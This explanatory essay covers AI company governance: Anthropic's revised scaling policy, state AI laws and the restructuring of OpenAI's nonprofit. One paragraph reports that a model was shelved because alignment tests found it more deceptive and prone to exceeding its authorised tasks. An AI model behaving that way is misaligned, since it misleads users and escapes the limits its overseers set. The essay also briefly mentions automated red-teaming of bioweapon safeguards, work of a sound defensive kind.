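The change divided people who follow the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic author published the same day, argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. The author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. A critic replied in the post's discussion that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was bound. Mowshowitz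 reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund saw gains in transparency but worried that competitors would now weaken their own policies.

By Joseph's test, Anthropic should lose some trust, though not everyone thought the change was silly. Joseph himself had argued that careless companies would pull ahead, but he was arguing against pausing in 2024, when the models were not very dangerous. He had said plainly that Anthropic should pause if the models became dangerous and the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic also loosened its commitment in advance, acknowledging that the situation it feared, with a responsible company stopping while reckless ones went on, had not yet arisen.

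Anthropic has replaced the old duty with public goals, on which it grades itself. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapon safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Goals like this can produce useful work, but Anthropic does not have to hold back a model if it misses one.

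### Whether safety findings can stop a release

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 precautions in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not established that it could. The policy worked much as Joseph had described, since the uncertain result was enough to trigger the precautions and the safeguards were ready. Anthropic still maintains these safeguards, which include automatic filters for dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways past them.

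Anthropic did not have to give up a release, so the launch did not test whether it would. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a company that can adjust the requirement just before a launch is under somewhat less pressure than Joseph described.

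OpenAI provided a better test in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. So a safety finding can stop a release at a company under intense commercial pressure. However, OpenAI did not go long without a new product, as it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, which makes it easier to hold back than one that is dangerous only when misused.

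On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7%.

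Joseph had said that people need not follow incentives, and in this case Anthropic did accept a delay that its policy no longer required. The investors' reaction suggests that a short pause may hurt a company less than Wiblin feared. It is weak evidence about a pause of a year or more, which Amodei has not offered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

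### From company policy to law

Joseph hoped companies would try out tests and precautions and publish what they learned for lawmakers to use. He never presented the policy as a substitute for regulation. Wiblin agreed, and thought such policies would reach their full potential only when legislation backed them and outsiders ran them.

Several American states have passed partial measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, one of the checks Joseph had mentioned. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE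 Act* (2026).

Illinois has gone further on audits, for which Joseph said in 2024 that no suitable auditors existed. Its SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

These laws follow the company policies closely enough that Joseph's hope looks largely justified. They also share the policies' weakness of letting developers write their own rules. California requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but the developer may change that framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic also meets the state's requirements through separate compliance documents, so a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become a legal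 duty.

Fortune (2026) reported that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, had asked the government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, was unconvinced when Anthropic made a similar proposal for global coordination that June. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

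Anthropic's own lobbying has been harder to interpret. In October 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discussed the company's leaked draft of a federal bill. He thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

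## Rose Chan Loui's legal analysis of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's commitments as a charity were harder to rewrite than Anthropic's safety policy, because two state attorneys general could sue the company over them. In 2024 OpenAI tried to drop most of them. Wiblin asked Chan Loui whether the law allowed that, and what the business would owe the charity in return.

### A charity that owned a company

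By 2019 OpenAI had raised $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted from donors. It then set up a limited partnership, which the nonprofit owned together with employees and early investors. Microsoft invested in an operating company below the partnership. The nonprofit controlled both through a general partner, so its board could tell the business what to do.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Chan Loui counts five protections in this structure. The nonprofit had complete control, and its board had to serve the charitable purpose. A majority of directors had to be independent. OpenAI capped the profits of investors and employees, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft and the other investors would lose their claim on profits and technology once OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened.

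Some of these were weaker than they sounded. OpenAI counted a director as independent if he or she owned no equity in it, so Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI did not disqualify him. The cap also let Microsoft earn 100 times its investment, so on $10 billion it could collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake. Wiblin had heard other estimates of when the nonprofit would start to benefit, some as low as $200 billion, and outsiders could not tell which was right.

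### The plan and the case for it

Under the 2024 plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would no longer control it. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors who could demand their money back if the conversion took more than two years. The investors also wanted the profit cap removed, at least for themselves.

The new company's directors would be free to consider the public good, whereas a charity's directors must serve its purpose. Chan Loui called a public benefit corporation's public goal "aspirational" and thought people mostly saw the annual report on its good works as public relations.

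Chan Loui and Wiblin largely accepted OpenAI's original reason for taking investors' money, which was that donations could not pay for frontier research and a purely donor-funded OpenAI would have become irrelevant. It is not unusual for a charity to own a business. Chan Loui gave the example of a spaghetti factory that pays its taxes and passes the remaining profit to its charitable parent. OpenAI differed in having so much outside investment that the business dwarfed the charity.

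The harder question was whether the nonprofit now had to give up control. Chan Loui thought its directors could argue that investors would not put in more money unless it did, and that the charity could not pursue its purpose through a company that had fallen behind Google and Anthropic. Wiblin wondered whether SoftBank or some other investor might accept a hundredfold cap on returns even if Microsoft would not. The claim about investors was probably the weakest point in OpenAI's case, because the company was still raising billions under the old structure, but neither Chan Loui nor Wiblin could see the negotiations.

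### What control was worth

Chan Loui thought no payment could fully replace the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's purpose was to influence how people build AGI, and control let it do this from inside one of the few companies likely to build it. It would have far less influence as an ordinary grant-maker. Wiblin added that foundations working on AI already struggled to spend a few billion dollars well, but that technical safety research was becoming expensive enough to absorb more.

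If the board sold, it would give up both a share of future profits and control of the company. Wiblin used an example to show why the profit share was hard to price. If OpenAI is certain to make $200 billion, all of it goes to investors and staff, and the nonprofit's share is worth nothing. But if there is a 99% chance that OpenAI makes nothing and a 1% chance that it makes $100 trillion, the nonprofit's share is worth about $1 trillion, because the nonprofit would collect nearly all of the $100 trillion. Chan Loui pointed out that investors were fighting to remove the cap, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought profits would never reach it.

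Control needed a separate price. Buyers often pay 20% to 40% extra for a controlling stake, and Wiblin thought governments and technology companies might pay much more for control of OpenAI. Chan Loui was less sure that an auction was the right comparison, because there might be no single controlling owner after the conversion. Wiblin said that, whatever the market price, the directors should refuse to sell unless they believed the money would do more for the mission than control would.

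The range Chan Loui had heard, $37 billion to $80 billion, was therefore a rough guide at best. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and the upper figure was simply half of that.

Wiblin also worried about the nonprofit being paid in shares. A private company can stop shareholders from selling for years, and by the time the nonprofit could sell, AGI might already exist and there would be little left to influence. He suggested a right to sell about 10% of the shares each year. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit needed cash, and compared holding only shares to waiting for someone to die so you can collect a bequest. She also wanted some of the shares to carry voting rights.

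Chan Loui was not confident that the nonprofit could win such terms. Its directors worked part-time, and its 2022 accounts showed only about $19 million in assets. The law required an arm's-length deal, in which each side bargains for itself, but Altman ran the business, sat on the nonprofit's board and now wanted equity. The nonprofit had its own lawyers, but she did not know whether it had its own valuation experts. Her colleague Jill Horwitz had found that when American hospitals converted from charities to businesses, some of the resulting foundations should have received a lot more.

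Chan Loui put her hopes in the attorneys general. If the case reached court, she expected the judge to order a larger payment at most. She could not imagine a judge telling OpenAI to keep its structure.

### Musk's offer and the judge's warning

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive shares and fund "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", a list that did not include AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, recorded in February 2025, Chan Loui explained why changing the nonprofit's purpose is legally difficult. A charity may change its purpose if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful (the charity has more assets than it needs). OpenAI could perhaps claim that its purpose was impracticable, but it would still have to choose a new purpose as close as possible to the old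 one.

In November, Chan Loui quoted OpenAI's original purpose, which was to fund AI research and distribute the results. Raising money from investors seemed to serve that purpose. By February she was using the wording then in force, which dated from 2020 and committed the nonprofit to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This made her case considerably stronger, because a company can win the race to AGI without benefiting everyone.

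On 10 February, Musk and his co-investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake, and Musk said the nonprofit would return to its original purpose. Chan Loui thought the directors could refuse, but that they had to consider the bid and explain why their own plan served the mission better, because they had in effect put the stake up for sale. The rumoured price at that point was $30 billion to $40 billion. Even Musk's figure was not obviously generous, because SoftBank was discussing an investment that valued OpenAI at $260 billion.

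Altman turned the offer down on Twitter almost immediately. Chan Loui called this a slip, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board and he was supposed to stay out of it. The bid failed, but it made a sale at a low price harder to defend.

Musk was also suing OpenAI, and in March Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before a trial. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI lawsuit*, and Chan Loui both saw more in the decision than a defeat for Musk. Chan Loui explained in 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that the judge was unsure whether Musk's past donations of more than $40 million gave him the right to sue. But the judge wrote that if the donations had created a trust and OpenAI had breached it, the balance would "certainly tip" towards him.

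The attorneys general, unlike Musk, had a clear right to sue. Chan Loui found it plausible that the judge was prompting them to act. She said that if they did not, the court could appoint another group to argue for the public.

By then Chan Loui had a better idea of OpenAI's defence. As she understood it, the company thought it was still pursuing its purpose because it had to reach AGI before less responsible developers and needed investors' money to do so. She objected that this confused benefiting humanity with being first. The argument isn't absurd if OpenAI is the safest developer, but a judge would find that very hard to establish.

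### OpenAI's reversal in May 2025

In April, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, the litigator Tyler Whitmer and two others drafted an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general to stop the restructuring. Three Nobel laureates signed it. The letter listed six safeguards at risk, four of which closely matched Chan Loui's list. The other two were the attorneys general's power to enforce the directors' duty to the mission and OpenAI's "stop and assist" promise to stop competing and help if another responsible project came close to AGI first. The letter also asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had enough staff and information to do its job.

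A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus" and insisted it remained committed to its founding principles.

Ten days before that reply, OpenAI had given up the central part of its plan. After talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. OpenAI still intended to remove the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a crowded market. Wiblin replied that if nobody expected such enormous returns, investors would not be so keen to remove the limit.

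Chan Loui was pleased, but cautious. "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" she asked in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*. She noticed that OpenAI had called the nonprofit a "large" shareholder and avoided saying "largest". She could accept a minority stake if the nonprofit had special rights over safety decisions, such as a veto, regardless of how many shares it owned. She thought investors should accept this too, if OpenAI meant what it said about its mission.

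Others were more suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz titled his post *OpenAI claims nonprofit will retain nominal control*. Whitmer warned in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* (2025) that the new plan could leave the nonprofit with only the appearance of control.

### The terms of October 2025

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a conditional statement of no objection the next day.

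Whitmer went through the result with Wiblin a week later in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours episode. He and the other campaigners at Not for Private Gain had compared the result with the December 2024 plan.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit could direct the business | Nonprofit only a minority shareholder | Nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can halt releases on safety grounds |
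| Mission and profit | Mission came first | No priority for the mission | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the profit caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Beyond investors' reach | No special protection | Company may sell it, and so may Microsoft until 2032 |
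| "Stop and assist" | In OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Still in the charter |

Chan Loui's main concern was control, and the terms on control came close to what she had suggested in May. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the nonprofit as also having the exclusive power to remove them, but Whitmer found that other shareholders can also do so with a two-thirds vote. That vote is a limited threat to the nonprofit's control. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must support the removal for it to pass, and shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in a year.

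The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, which under the California agreement can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Whitmer thought the committee could probably decide for itself what counted as a safety issue. In November 2025 its members were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor; Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

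All four were part-time directors, and the committee had no permanent staff, so Chan Loui's worry about an outmatched board remained. The nonprofit can use the company's employees and resources for oversight, but Whitmer wanted the committee to hire its own people. He and Wiblin wondered whether its members would dare to block a product worth billions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

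The payment is harder to judge. The nonprofit's $130 billion stake is worth far more than the $37 billion to $80 billion Chan Loui had heard in 2024, but mainly because OpenAI had become more valuable. As a share of the company, her range was roughly 24% to 51%, and the nonprofit's 26% is near the bottom. But the nonprofit also kept much of the control it had been expected to sell. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. The nonprofit therefore did not have to rely on the company's view of a fair price.

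The warrant partly replaces the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the cap. It gives the nonprofit more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI did not publish how many. The company said the nonprofit was well placed to become the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Whitmer said he couldn't tell whether the warrant would come close to replacing the cap or be nearly worthless.

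OpenAI also announced that the nonprofit would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", meaning technical work to help society cope with AI. Whitmer was glad about the resilience work, which sounded to him more like AI safety than anything in the December plan. The programme does not entirely settle Chan Loui's concern about cash, because the nonprofit's wealth is still mostly in shares, which it has to sell before it can spend the money.

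Her demand for directors without indirect financial interests was met less fully. The attorneys general required a majority of directors to be independent, under a definition somewhat stricter than the usual legal one. Yet Taylor's start-up sells services built on models from OpenAI and others, and D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. Altman, however, received no equity in the restructuring.

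The two boards also overlapped almost completely: Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have two such directors. Whitmer would have preferred that most nonprofit directors not sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards now have to put the mission first at the nonprofit and weigh it against profit at the company.

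Whitmer most regretted that the nonprofit lost its claim to AGI, which it was supposed to hold for everyone's benefit under the old structure, and called this a "poignant loss". Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft can now use OpenAI's technology until 2032, even after AGI arrives, although its access to confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Wiblin was less troubled by the nonprofit's loss, because he thought governments would have to use taxes to share the gains from AGI anyway, and he would not want people to depend on OpenAI's charity.

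### Who can enforce the deal

The attorneys general can enforce the priority of safety. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, members of the nonprofit's board must meet with their offices twice a year, and senior company staff must do so four times a year. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before accepting any limit on its powers, and both offices reserved the right to go to court. Whitmer thought shareholders might have a chance of enforcing the priority of safety too, since OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation. However, he knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission.

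Critics still thought the states had settled for too little. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported complaints that the agreement was full of holes. Whitmer thought the terms were far better than the December plan, and arguably better than the way the old structure had worked in practice, because the attorneys general were now paying attention. But he considered them a bad deal compared with what OpenAI had promised to be.

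Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to keep fighting, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers had hoped to hold the trial in autumn 2025, but it was delayed until 2026. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit, as Tabios reported, and the October 2025 terms remained in place. OpenAI had one year, until late October 2026, to appoint a second nonprofit director from outside the company's board.
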